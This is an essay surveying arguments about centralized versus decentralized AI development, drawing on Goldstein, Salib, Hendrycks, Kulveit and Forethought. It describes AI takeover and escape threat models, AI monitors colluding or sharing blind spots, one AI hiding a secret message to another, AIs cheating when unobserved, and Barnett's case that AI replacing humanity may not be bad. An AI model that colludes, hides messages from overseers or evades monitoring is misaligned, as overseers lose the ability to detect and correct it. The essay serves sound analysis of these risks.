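The comparison with Marx shows that a convincing story about runaway concentration can be wrong, but it doesn't show that people could avoid concentration the same way again. Industrial workers could strike, and governments needed them in factories and armies. If AIs do most of the work and the fighting, people will have much less to withhold. Some of the reforms that proved Marx wrong were also a response to movements that took warnings like his seriously.

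Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could lock in one set of values almost indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib point out that this argument starts with a "dominant institution" that no one can challenge militarily or economically, and that no such institution has ever existed. Elections, individual rights and the separation of powers are designed to prevent one. Goldstein and Salib also do not see why the many groups in a liberal society would agree to create one.

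A powerful AI may not need other AIs to agree before it takes control. Goldstein's own paper with Kirk-Giannini describes a world in which the first powerful AI disables its rivals before they can defend themselves. No institution has achieved total dominance before, but that is not very reassuring, because earlier rulers had to rely on human soldiers and officials. Goldstein and Salib respond to a version of this point, suggesting that a ruler's AIs might have their own goals and demand a share of the wealth. If so, citizens would depend on those AIs being disloyal to the ruler, and the AIs might not share what they won.

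The other part of the reply is that lock-in may matter less than people think, because well-governed markets can promote welfare even when the people in them are selfish. This depends on what welfare is, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledge. Markets tend to give people what they want, which may not be what is good for them.

Goldstein and Salib concede that AI could break democracy in one respect, because creating new voters would be cheap. If each AI had a vote, a company that ran 201 million AIs could outvote a country's 200 million human voters. A developer might be able to give every copy the same opinions, while parents can't control their children's politics very precisely. Elections would then go to whoever could afford the most computing power.

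Goldstein and Salib suggest several remedies. The law could deny a vote to AIs that only do what a particular person wants, cap AIs' total share of the vote, or limit how many copies of an AI anyone may make. It could also require new AIs to vary in their politics or hold basic liberal values. All these rules require someone to count AIs and inspect how developers make them. That would be much harder if anyone could download an advanced AI and copy it in private, so the most decentralized kind of development could undermine the institutions they want to save.

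Faith in liberal institutions can make decentralized development seem less urgent. Goldstein and Salib consider a democracy in which one private company owns all the AI labor. They think voters could easily tax the company, regulate it or take it over, because nearly everyone would gain. This seems optimistic if the company's AIs are also the best strategists and hackers in the country.

They do oppose handing power to a small group in the hope that it will create an excellent future. Suppose a well-meaning group has a 20 percent chance of achieving half of the best possible value and otherwise achieves nothing, while liberal institutions are certain to achieve 45 percent. Handing power to the group then has an expected value of 0.2 × 50 = 10 percent, less than a quarter of the liberal figure. These numbers are invented, and someone who expected liberal institutions to achieve only 5 percent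 would reach the opposite conclusion.

### The fear of people with too much power

Other arguments for decentralizing AI would hold even if AIs were obedient tools. For example, Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, compares a single successful AI project to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts whoever uses it. He argues that most people have some selfish or cruel desires, which they restrain partly because others reward decency and punish its absence. Someone who controlled the only advanced AI would no longer depend on anyone's approval, and people might stop telling them unwelcome truths.

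A single project would also not need to satisfy customers, since they could not go elsewhere, and it would always have a reason to put off sharing power. Cotton-Barratt thinks that even if it treated everyone well, there would be something wrong with making the rest of the world live at its mercy. Even three projects would be much safer than one, because they would compete for customers and could punish one another for bad behavior, although they might collude.

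This closely resembles Millidge's reasoning about AIs. Both think that agents behave well when they have roughly equal power and need one another. But Cotton-Barratt applies the idea to the people and organizations that control AI, where there is ample historical evidence. He deliberately presents one side of the case and accepts that a single project might keep safety standards higher.

Other writers also worry about AI concentrating power. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* says that sharing AI capabilities broadly would make it harder for a few people to seize power, but that wide distribution has dangers too. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) worries that a handful of private companies will decide who can work on the most advanced AI. He also takes AI-enabled weapons seriously and doesn't want openness without limits, so he proposes a well-funded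 research commons. Ben Goertzel, who founded SingularityNET, a decentralized marketplace for AI services, has long argued that no single company or government should control advanced AI.

### Ten AIs or one

In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do worry about the AIs themselves. Suppose each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If one AI ends up in control, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If a large population of AIs shares power, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side and may be able to protect people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore tentatively prefer many AIs, unless those AIs would fight constantly and kill people in the process.

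Someone who values the future in proportion to the resources that go to good ends would value a guaranteed tenth of all resources no more than a one-in-ten chance of getting all of them. Most people would much rather have the guaranteed tenth, since it could be more than enough for humanity to survive and live well.

The thought experiment assumes that AIs turn out well or badly independently of one another. If each of ten AIs had a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If all ten developers used the same flawed training method, their AIs might all turn out badly together, and the chance would stay at 10 percent.

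Most of the paper uses the model of attacks, defenses and lags described earlier to estimate how likely a multipolar outcome is. The basic version rules out bargains and assumes that there are only two AIs, that they know which came first, and that an attack either succeeds completely or fails. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that in cyberwarfare, at least when both sides invest little, attack is probably easier than defense. A lone winner is therefore quite likely in the basic model, though this depends heavily on the numbers used. In one of their examples, the second AI lags by about 15 days, an attack takes about 30 days and a defense about 3, and the chance of a lone winner is only 0.3 percent.

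A more realistic version lets AIs decide whether an attack is worthwhile. Suppose an AI values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 50. It will attack if its chance of success is above 20 percent. If punishment by the other AIs would lower the value of a failed attack to −100, the chance would have to be above 80 percent. The paper argues that having more AIs would also discourage attacks, because a would-be ruler has to defeat all of them. With a 90 percent chance of beating each rival separately, an AI would have a 59 percent chance of beating five and a 35 percent chance of beating ten. Uncertainty about who is ahead also helps, because an AI that might be behind has more reason to defend itself.

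One of their proposals is to limit AIs' access to resources such as computing power. Suppose the leading AI needs 100 days to prepare an attack, and a second AI, which is 51 days behind, needs 50 days to prepare a defense. The attack would be ready on day 100, one day before the defense. If scarcer resources made both take 50% longer, the attack would be ready on day 150 and the defense on day 126, so both AIs would survive. Sutton counts limits on computing power as centralized control, but in this model they help to keep power decentralized.

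Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not conclude that more organizations should build advanced AI. More developers would narrow the gap between the leader and its rivals, but would also make it harder for humanity to decide not to build dangerous AI and to find and disable any that escaped. They suspect that these drawbacks might cancel out the benefit. They are more confident about making failed attacks worse for the attacker and helping developers fix security flaws before releasing an AI.

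The table compares the main arguments on the four premises.

| | AIs will cooperate | People will share in it | Power will stay spread out | The gains outweigh the dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Yes | Hopes so, but accepts AI successors | Wants it | Yes |
| Foresight Institute | If they cannot use force | On the same condition | If nobody grows too large | Yes |
| *Multipolar AI is Underrated* | With the right tools | With the right tools | Open question | Undecided |
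| Goldstein and Salib | Under liberal institutions | Through votes and taxes | Likely in liberal democracies | Case does not rest on many developers |
| Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein | Not assumed | If enough AIs share human values | Doubtful without help | Unsure about adding developers |
| Cotton-Barratt | Not needed | Not needed | Fears collusion | Leaves open |

Of these, only Sutton relies mainly on the willingness of AIs to get along. Millidge argues much more fully that AIs would converge on cooperative norms, but he calls his series highly speculative, and in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* he treats the survival of human values as partly dependent on how well people align AI. Most of the case for decentralized development therefore rests on institutions or on distrust of concentrated power, and would hold even if AIs did not converge on cooperative norms.

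### When AIs cooperate too well

Decentralization might not protect people if AIs are extremely good at cooperating, because that protection depends on AIs remaining separate and restraining one another.

AIs might merge instead of trading, as Millidge suggests in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*. Suppose two AIs control 50 units of resources each, and each spends 10 guarding against the other. If they create a joint successor that devotes half its resources to each one's goals, both get 50 units' worth of what they want instead of 40. Any third AI then faces one opponent with 100 units, so it has a strong reason to join as well. If this continues, the AIs merge into a singleton through peaceful, voluntary deals.

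Such a singleton would not necessarily be bad for people. If AIs that cared about humans had a tenth of the power before the merger, they might secure a tenth of the resources for human purposes. But people could not correct a mistake in the merger's terms, and they would have no rival AI to turn to if the singleton stopped honoring those terms.

Mergers could also be difficult, because each AI would have to be sure that the successor had the agreed goals, and an AI that handed over its resources first would risk losing everything. If AIs could inspect and verify one another's code, as the Foresight Institute hopes, ordinary agreements would be easier to keep, but much of this obstacle to merging would also disappear. A law against large mergers might help, provided someone could still enforce it against the AIs.

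Collusion is a danger even if AIs never merge, because many safety plans use AIs to watch other AIs. If three monitors each miss one dangerous act in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only one act in a thousand will get past all three. If the monitors are copies with the same blind spots, one in ten will. If they have agreed to protect the AI they are watching, they may report nothing.

AIs might hide an agreement to conspire against people in messages that people can read. The Foresight Institute describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI had bad inside information about Microsoft that it was not allowed to reveal. When asked for investment advice, it talked about clouds on the horizon. The answer baffled human readers, but another AI worked out the hidden warning. The experiment shows that one AI can pass a secret message to another, but not that AIs would choose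 to conspire against people.

One reply is that AIs of unrelated design seem less likely to collude, as a reader argues in a comment on *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. This is plausible because AIs with different training may not share blind spots, recognize each other's hidden signals or want the same things. The reader adds that people could decide the outcome of a conflict between two AIs that they could not defeat on their own.

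But if very different AIs can trade despite their differences, they can probably collude too. Companies with different owners, products and cultures still manage to fix prices. Competition authorities break up these cartels partly by offering leniency to the first member that confesses, and people might similarly reward AIs for reporting one another. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, raising the payoff for betrayal from 5 to 21 raises the weight each side must give to the future to keep cooperating from 0.5 to 0.9. This would only work if people reliably gave the rewards and the AIs believed they would.

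Having many developers does not guarantee that their AIs will have unrelated designs. A hundred companies could all adapt the same downloadable model, or train different models on nearly the same text. A single project could instead build several very different AIs to check one another. If different designs do prevent collusion, a government would do better to require them directly than to rely on the number of companies. However, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that the more AIs differ, the less likely it is that one alignment method will work for all of them.

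## From destructive competition to centralized control

Many people who fear a world of competing AIs expect those AIs to trade, mostly obey the law and make somebody rich, rather than go to war. Their fear is that competition will gradually strip away what people care about. This could happen in several ways. Better agreements between AIs would prevent only some of them, and so would putting one project in charge.

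### When everyone has to keep up

Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" illustrates the simplest kind of trap with a thousand fish farms on one lake. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each also produces waste that costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. A waste filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700.

Then one farmer switches off his filter. He earns $999 while the others drop to $699, so they start to copy him. When over 300 farms have stopped filtering, even the polluters earn less than they did when everyone ran a filter. But each remaining farm still gains by switching off its filter, because it saves $300 and loses only $1 to its own waste. So eventually every farm stops filtering, and they all earn nothing again.

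The filter could stand for anything that people value and a ruthless rival can do without, such as weekends or safety tests. Alexander thinks life is tolerable today partly because people have spare resources, bodies can only work so hard, and companies need human customers and employees. Advanced AI could weaken all three conditions. Easily copied AIs could use up any spare resources, software doesn't sleep, and companies run by AIs might sell mainly to other AIs.

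Everyone in this kind of trap would gain if they all stopped competing this way. The fish farmers need only agree to use the filters and check that everyone does, and AIs might be better than people at both. A belief in cooperative AI societies is therefore a direct answer to Alexander's argument, as is Millidge's point that competition produced human kindness.

### Selection for selfish AIs

Competition could also change what AIs are like. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AIs will evolve much as animals do. Natural selection doesn't require genes, only three conditions:

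- Individuals differ from one another.
- New individuals resemble earlier ones.
- Some kinds spread faster than others.

AIs seem likely to meet all three conditions, since developers build many kinds and copy whatever works. Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents can cheat when that is more profitable and behave honestly otherwise. If they earn more, other companies will buy or imitate them, even if nobody wants dishonest AIs. Hendrycks calls such agents "selfish" because they spread at the expense of others, whatever their intentions. Similarly, male lions kill rivals' cubs because lions that do so leave more descendants.

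A small advantage can be enough for AIs that cut corners to become as common as those that don't. If 1 percent of AIs cut corners and multiply 5 percent faster than the rest in each generation, they start at a ratio of 1 to 99 and catch up when 1.05ⁿ = 99, which takes about 94 generations. That would be more than two thousand years for humans, but less than two years for AIs if companies replaced them every week.

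Hendrycks accepts that AIs may cooperate with one another, but he thinks the forces behind that cooperation would exclude people. Returning favors makes sense only while the other side has something to offer, and AIs may have as little reason to cooperate with people as people have to cooperate with ravens. Animals also help their relatives, but humans are more closely related to cows than to AIs. A group of AIs that had to support humans might also lose to a group that did not.

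He doesn't count on intelligence to make AIs kind, either. That would require AIs to discover moral truths and act on them, and those truths would have to be good for humans. An AI that discovered it should maximize pleasure might decide to replace people with digital minds that needed less space and energy.

The weakest part of the argument is its claim about which traits selection will favor. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by keeping the animals they liked, and customers may likewise prefer AIs they can trust. Hendrycks answers that customers reward AIs that seem trustworthy, even if they aren't. Volkswagen, for example, sold cars that ran cleanly during emissions tests but polluted more on the road. How AIs evolve would then depend on how well buyers and regulators can detect bad behavior. Hendrycks also says the open question is how intense selection will be, and he expects it to be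 strongest if AIs change quickly, vary widely and face fierce competition. His three conditions for selection show that it will occur, but not that it will overwhelm people's efforts to guide it.

### When good values are a handicap

If engineers learn to build AIs that want exactly what their owners want, human values could survive even though people would be much worse than AIs at almost every job. Just as someone too weak to fight can hire a bodyguard, people could have AIs earn money and defend territory for them.

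In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a reason for optimism that he called the strategy-stealing assumption. A person trying to create a happy world and an AI trying to make paper clips both need resources first. If the AI finds a good way to get them, the person can copy the method, and the two differ only in what they eventually do with the resources. People with good values should therefore be able to keep roughly the share of influence they start with.

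But good values may rule out some of the best competitive strategies. Decent people might refuse to deceive or torture, and might stop to consider whether a plan is right while a rival carries it out. They also have fragile bodies to protect. A more extreme rival, a "pure expander" that wants only to grow, might burn most of a galaxy's resources to reach the next galaxy slightly sooner. Copying this strategy would be useless to anyone who wanted those resources for another purpose, whether to live in the galaxy or to turn it into paper clips.

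Suppose a pure expander doubles its resources in every period, while a community that spends a little on music and medicine multiplies its own by 1.9. After 90 periods, the expander has about 100 times as much as the community. An agreement to slow down would not help, because the expander wants only growth. Pure expanders are therefore a harder problem for optimists than the fish farms, and even AIs that kept every promise would not solve it.

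One reply is that the community could put off music until it is safe. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* discusses this strategy, in which groups compete as hard as anyone at first and turn to what they value later. It works only if the community does become safe and still cares about music by then.

Another reply is that defense may be easier than attack in space. An attacker must send forces across enormous distances, while a defender can draw on everything around its own star. If the community could hold off a much larger enemy with a small fraction of its resources, it could keep what it had even as its share of the universe shrank. Assadi points out that some hunter-gatherers on remote islands were safe from farmers until ships could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach.

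He is unsure whether defense will have the advantage, and there are reasons to doubt it. The most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge an attack, and destroying a star system may be easier than capturing it. Better weapons could end defenders' protection in space, as better ships did for the islanders. Even a strong defense would not stop pure expanders from taking unclaimed galaxies first.

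If defense isn't enough, the remaining option is to prevent anyone from creating pure expanders, or to stop the expanders while they are small. Someone would need the power to inspect and overrule every AI developer, and possibly every AI, for as long as the danger lasted. The fear of pure expanders leads more directly to central control than any other fear about competition.

### A future that nobody chose

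Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming, which no one decided on for humanity as a whole and no one could have stopped. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, so farmers won most fights over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming themselves.

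An evolutionary future need not be bad. People alive today, for example, may be glad that farming spread. But digital minds could evolve much faster. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might stop being conscious altogether if consciousness didn't help them compete.

Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many independent actors, or a strong advantage for defense. If the absence of all three would make such a future inevitable, its probability is at least

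*P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination) × *P*(no strong defense),

where each probability assumes that the earlier protections have failed. Someone who put these at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 would have to accept a chance of at least 21 percent, provided humanity did not go extinct or lose control to AIs first.

Assadi concludes that dismissing the possibility requires great confidence that at least one protection will exist. Several moderately likely protections could together justify that confidence. If each had a 79 percent chance of appearing after the earlier ones had failed, the minimum probability of the outcome would be just under 1 percent. The actual probability could be higher because a world government could exist and still fail to use its power well.

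Cooperative AIs could supply the second protection. Assadi cites fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who prevented overfishing in the 1970s without help from the state. They limited licenses, drew lots for fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and checked on one another. AIs might manage much larger agreements, perhaps by building robots to enforce them. Assadi says anyone confident that AIs would coordinate almost perfectly could reasonably consider an evolutionary future very unlikely.

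He doesn't share that confidence. Advanced AIs may understand their own neural networks no better than people understand their brains, and technology could help liars as much as it helps inspectors. In a 2015 contest, programmers tried to hide a flaw in software for verifying nuclear disarmament. The winning program looked correct but could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. A country could use such a flaw to get credit for destroying weapons it had kept.

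### Losing influence without losing a fight

People could also lose control of the future even if no AI tried to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to keep running. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. It is easy to overlook how much this dependence protects people because no society has ever been without it.

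In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to workers for more than a century. If AIs became better and cheaper at nearly everything, that share could fall toward zero. A company that kept human managers would lose business to one that did not, so even reluctant owners would have to hand over decisions to AIs. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say in what the economy is for. In the worse one, AIs outbid them for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs in a very rich world.

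Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to cause losses in others. Voters might try to protect their incomes, but companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. AIs might also write most of the news and become many people's closest companions. In the past, an ideology that was too harmful to its believers tended to die out as it lost them, but that limit would disappear if AIs could keep the ideology going.

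Unlike Hendrycks's argument, this one doesn't depend on AIs becoming selfish. A perfectly obedient AI could take over a worker's job, lobby against a tax on its owner and help the police prevent a protest. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning each AI with its designer's intentions would not be enough.

The argument assumes that AIs will replace nearly all human work. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes an economic model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages depend on the pace and extent of automation. If automation is slow enough, there is always enough work for people and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, and AIs eventually do everything below that limit, wages collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that scenarios of gradual disempowerment also assume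 uninterrupted progress in AI. A war or a treaty could interrupt that progress, but this would only delay the problem unless the interruption was permanent.

### Taxes, votes and oil

Democracies could replace wages lost to AI by taxing the companies that own the AIs. If AI raised a country's output from 100 to 1,000 while wages fell from 60 to zero, a tax of 6 percent of output would replace all the lost wages. The government could easily afford to support everyone, but people would depend on it continuing to choose to do so.

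To explain why it might, Goldstein and Salib draw on a model from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. When revolution threatens, the rich may promise to share their wealth, but the poor expect them to break the promise once the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable because taxes then depend on the median voter, the one in the middle when voters are ranked by how much redistribution they want, and the vote is difficult to take away. People in today's democracies already have this protection, so they would not need to win it from the owners of AI.

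Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voting rights would last. Taking them away is difficult partly because rulers need the cooperation of the people who would lose them. A government with AI police and AI officials would need much less cooperation. In the Acemoglu–Robinson model, the rich share power because they fear revolution, so they would have no reason to share it if that fear were permanently removed.

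Goldstein and Salib say it is hard to know whether revolution will become less of a threat, because new technology could also give ordinary citizens more powerful weapons. Those weapons might help save democracy, but they could kill huge numbers of people, and preventing their spread is one of the main reasons for centralizing AI.

Resource-rich states offer some evidence on what happens when governments depend less on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live largely on income from oil or other resources. Such states can do without most people's taxes and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. *Is progress inevitable*, an online essay, replies that Norway, Canada, Australia and Botswana have resource-based economies and still include ordinary people in their institutions. It also claims that basically no countries became less liberal after discovering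 great natural wealth.

That claim is too strong. Venezuela was an oil-rich democracy for decades before it became authoritarian, although oil was only one of the causes. But the essay's examples show that resource wealth need not ruin a well-established democracy. They are less useful as a guide to full automation, because no government has yet been able to do without its people entirely. Norway, for example, still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army.

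### What one project could fix

Centralized development is supposed to solve three more immediate problems.

The first is racing. Hendrycks imagines wartime leaders who believe that giving AI weapons more freedom carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of them, but that refusing means certain defeat, so they take the risk. If their enemy reasons the same way and the two risks are independent, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one side loses control, and neither gains an advantage. AI companies may similarly skip safety tests because they expect their rivals to skip them, whereas a project with no rivals could take the time to run them.

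Another concern is the spread of dangerous capabilities. If every organization with a dangerous AI has an independent 1 percent chance each year of misusing it or letting someone steal it, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 5 percent with five organizations and about 63 percent with a hundred.

Finally, someone has to be able to stop a harmful trend. Suppose five developers would each agree to a necessary pause with a probability of 80 percent. If they decide independently, all five will agree only 33 percent of the time, while a single developer would agree 80 percent of the time. But if the single developer refused, no competitor could show that a safer approach works.

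A single project would do less about the slower processes. If it sold its AI to thousands of companies, they would still replace their workers and copy whichever agents made the most money. Stopping pure expanders would take a permanent authority that reached everywhere people or AIs settled. A research project could provide this only by becoming or creating a singleton, which would again raise Bostrom's worry about a ruler nobody could correct.

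| What goes wrong | Would it help if AIs kept agreements? | Would it help to have one project? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sacrifices something to keep up | Yes, because all would gain | Yes, among the developers it replaces |
| Selfish AIs spread | Only if the agreements protect people | Only if it also controls how others adapt its AIs |
| Pure expanders outgrow everyone | No, because they don't want to slow down | Only if it can stop them everywhere and permanently |
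| People gradually lose influence | Only if people remain part of the agreements | Not if it sells AI widely |

This may be why several writers who take destructive competition seriously don't call for a single project. Alexander hoped that one superintelligence with human values would end the competition, but Hendrycks urges companies and countries to cooperate on an unprecedented scale. He also wants AIs with different goals to join with humans to restrain any AI that tries to seize power, and he would withhold rights from AIs for several decades so that people could still remove dangerous ones. Salib and Goldstein propose almost the opposite, which is to give AIs contract and property rights.

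Assadi thinks that coordination among independent actors may be a more promising goal than a world government, which could become a permanent tyranny. He also suspects that we may be unable to do much about evolutionary futures. Kulveit and colleagues want research on how to measure and protect human influence, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. So one can consistently accept most of the pessimists' case and still oppose centralized development.

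### Would one Western project help?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines a proposal to centralize the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by merging Western efforts into one project that would work closely with the US government. AGI roughly means AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people can.

Forethought expects a merger to reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams within the merged project could still race one another, and regulation could slow companies down without a merger. Competition also has some safety benefits, because it gives companies reasons to look for faults in their rivals' systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

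Merging Western AI projects could either increase or reduce the American lead over China. Combining their computing power might increase it, which would give the United States more time to pause before building superhuman AI. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and a lack of new ideas might also slow the American project. If the government had justified the merger by the need to beat China, pausing might be politically harder even with a large lead.

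Forethought expects a single project's model weights, the numbers that encode what an AI has learned, to be harder to steal because the project would have fewer security systems to defend and more government help. But it would also be a more tempting target, and a very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. Forethought thinks centralization is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive to steal the weights.

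The clearest effect of merging projects is to concentrate power. A merged project would have no Western competitor to expose its misconduct or push it to sell its best AI to the public. With fewer outside experts watching, its leaders could more easily build an AI with a hidden loyalty to them and use it in a coup. The law could require the project to share access and accept outside checks, but Forethought worries that a very powerful project might ignore such rules.

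Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether centralization would be good or bad, but its best guess is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. This judgment partly reflects its view that misaligned AI has less than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone who put the chance at 50 percent might accept a greater risk of dictatorship for even a modest improvement in safety. Forethought also says it could be wrong about whether the government can protect several projects, or how much China would speed up.

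It rejects the claim that a merger is bound to happen anyway. Training costs may drive out smaller developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, at least two companies can profit. To keep a leader from pulling too far ahead, governments could require it to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one.

Forethought thinks the choice between one AI project and several matters less than how well the chosen arrangement is designed. A central project could do only the basic training and safety tests, then let many private companies adapt and sell the models. Alternatively, a central body could require separate companies to get its permission before training a much more powerful AI. Both arrangements centralize the most dangerous step and leave much of the rest to competition.

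### How much trust would each strategy need?

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how these beliefs fit together. An excellent future has a value of 1, and a lost or worthless future has a value of 0.

With centralized development, suppose there is a 0.9 chance of surviving the transition to advanced AI. Let *r* be the chance that the project's AI is aligned and that the people who control it use their power well. If either condition fails, the future is worth 0. The expected value is

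0.9*r*.

With decentralized development, suppose the chance of survival is only 0.8, because of racing and the spread of dangerous capabilities. Let *q* be the chance that a cooperative society including humans emerges. If it does not, the future is still worth 0.1, because some groups may protect something of value. Success adds 0.7, for a total of 0.8, which leaves room for some waste and conflict. The expected value is

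0.8(0.1 + 0.7*q*).

The two strategies are equally good when

*q* = (0.9*r* − 0.08) / 0.56.

| Chance that central control goes well (*r*) | Chance of a cooperative society needed to prefer decentralization (*q*) |
|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | above 0.02 |
| 0.3 | above 0.34 |
| 0.5 | above 0.66 |
| 0.7 | above 0.98 |

Two people who both think a cooperative society has a 50 percent chance can therefore disagree about policy if one gives central control a 50 percent chance of going well and the other gives it 30 percent. Only the first should prefer central control. Trust in the central project (*r*) matters at least as much here as belief in cooperative AIs (*q*). Raising *r* by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the value of centralization, while raising *q* by 0.1 adds 0.056 to the value of decentralization.

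High trust is also harder to justify than it may seem, because *r* is the probability that the AI is aligned and that its controllers then use it well. If each step has a 70 percent chance, *r* is only 0.49.

The other numbers can matter just as much. If a decentralized world had only a 0.6 chance of surviving the transition, the required *q* at *r* = 0.5 would rise from 0.66 to 0.93. If instead failed cooperation still left a future worth 0.3, with success still worth 0.8, the required *q* would fall from 0.66 to about 0.53.

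The calculation also treats *r* and *q* as separate, although they partly depend on the same facts. If alignment is very difficult, a single project is more likely to build an AI that ignores its controllers, and a society of many AIs is less likely to include people. Learning that alignment is harder than expected would lower the value of both strategies and favor whichever depended less on alignment.

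## From a valuable AI civilization to a lower priority for extinction risk

A person who expects AIs to build a good society may conclude that the world should worry less about AI replacing humanity. Matthew Barnett, who has since cofounded an AI startup, made an argument like this in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024). He thinks how strong the argument is depends on what a person believes matters most, and he considers three possibilities.

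Total utilitarians who care about the far future want to fill the cosmos with happy beings. AIs will try to satisfy their own preferences whether or not those match ours. Barnett therefore thinks that, on this utilitarian view, both aligning AIs with people and delaying AI to get alignment right may have roughly no value.

Other people care most that the human species continues, which makes both alignment and delay clearly worthwhile. Barnett calls this view "human species preservationism". He rejects it because it could justify delaying a cure for aging by a century, with billions of people dying as a result, to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. He also considers it speciesist, because it rules out in advance that an AI civilization could be as valuable as ours.

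The remaining possibility is to care most about people who are alive now or soon will be. Alignment is then clearly valuable, since AIs that shared people's preferences would not kill them. But delaying AI would harm them by postponing medical advances that might save many of them. Barnett guesses that delay does more harm than good unless AI has at least a one-in-three chance of causing extinction or something similarly bad.

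He finds the utilitarian and present-focused views the most convincing. So he supports useful work on alignment, mainly for the sake of people alive today, and generally opposes pausing AI.

### What it is worth to prevent replacement

As in the opening section, let *H* be the value of the long-run future if humans stay in charge and *A* its value if an AI civilization replaces them. Work that lowers the chance of replacement by Δ*p*, and changes nothing else, has a long-run value of

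Δ*p*(*H* − *A*).

Lowering the chance of an empty world by the same amount is worth Δ*p* × *H*. In the table, *H* is 1 and Δ*p* is 0.01, or one percentage point.

| Value of an AI-led future (*A*) | Preventing replacement | Preventing an empty world |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 1.1 | −0.001 | 0.01 |

If *A* is 0.1, preventing replacement is worth nine-tenths as much as preventing an empty world, so the argument changes very little. If *A* is 0.9, it is worth a tenth as much. If *A* is 1.1, a strict total utilitarian should regret efforts to prevent replacement, even though they might save everyone alive. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay, criticizes this kind of reasoning, warning that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe of blissful AIs. Barnett accepts that utilitarianism could favor replacement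 but thinks it reasonable not to be a strict utilitarian about it.

The formula depends on who controls the future rather than on whether any humans survive. If AIs took over and left a few million people on a comfortable reserve, *A* would hardly change. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* treats a takeover as likely to make the future much worse even if it doesn't kill everyone.

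Nobody knows what *A* is. In early 2025, discussing his post *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, Barnett argued that an AI civilization could be far better or far worse than ours, and that we should suspend judgment until we know more.

Even if *A* and *H* were equal on average, there could be a good reason to wait. Suppose *H* is 1 and *A* is equally likely to be 0.4 or 1.6. Giving AIs control today would be worth 1 on average. If people first found out which kind of AIs they had, they could keep control in the bad case and give it up in the good one, for an average of 1.3. They can make that choice later only if they still have control, which they probably can't get back once they lose it.

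When a reader raised this point, Barnett replied that it assumes human values are the right basis for the choice. He is right that the extra 0.3 exists only if people discover the truth and act on it. If they would never give up control, waiting would be worth 1, the same as handing it over today.

### Minds that resemble ours

Barnett thinks *A* could be close to *H*, mainly because unaligned AIs would probably be conscious and would share many human ideas about what is valuable.

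Barnett argues that consciousness is unlikely to be rare. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If both octopuses and humans are conscious, consciousness probably evolved more than once. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind handles information, whatever the mind is made of. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that a thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its parts at once, and an AI might do the same. Even an AI with a pointless goal might then enjoy achieving it, much as a person may enjoy owning a luxury watch.

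The octopus suggests that consciousness evolves readily in animals, but it is weaker evidence about AI consciousness than it first appears. Octopuses and humans both have nerve cells and evolved to keep a fragile body alive, whereas AIs have a very different origin. People who think of intelligence as just the ability to achieve goals see no reason for it to come with feelings.

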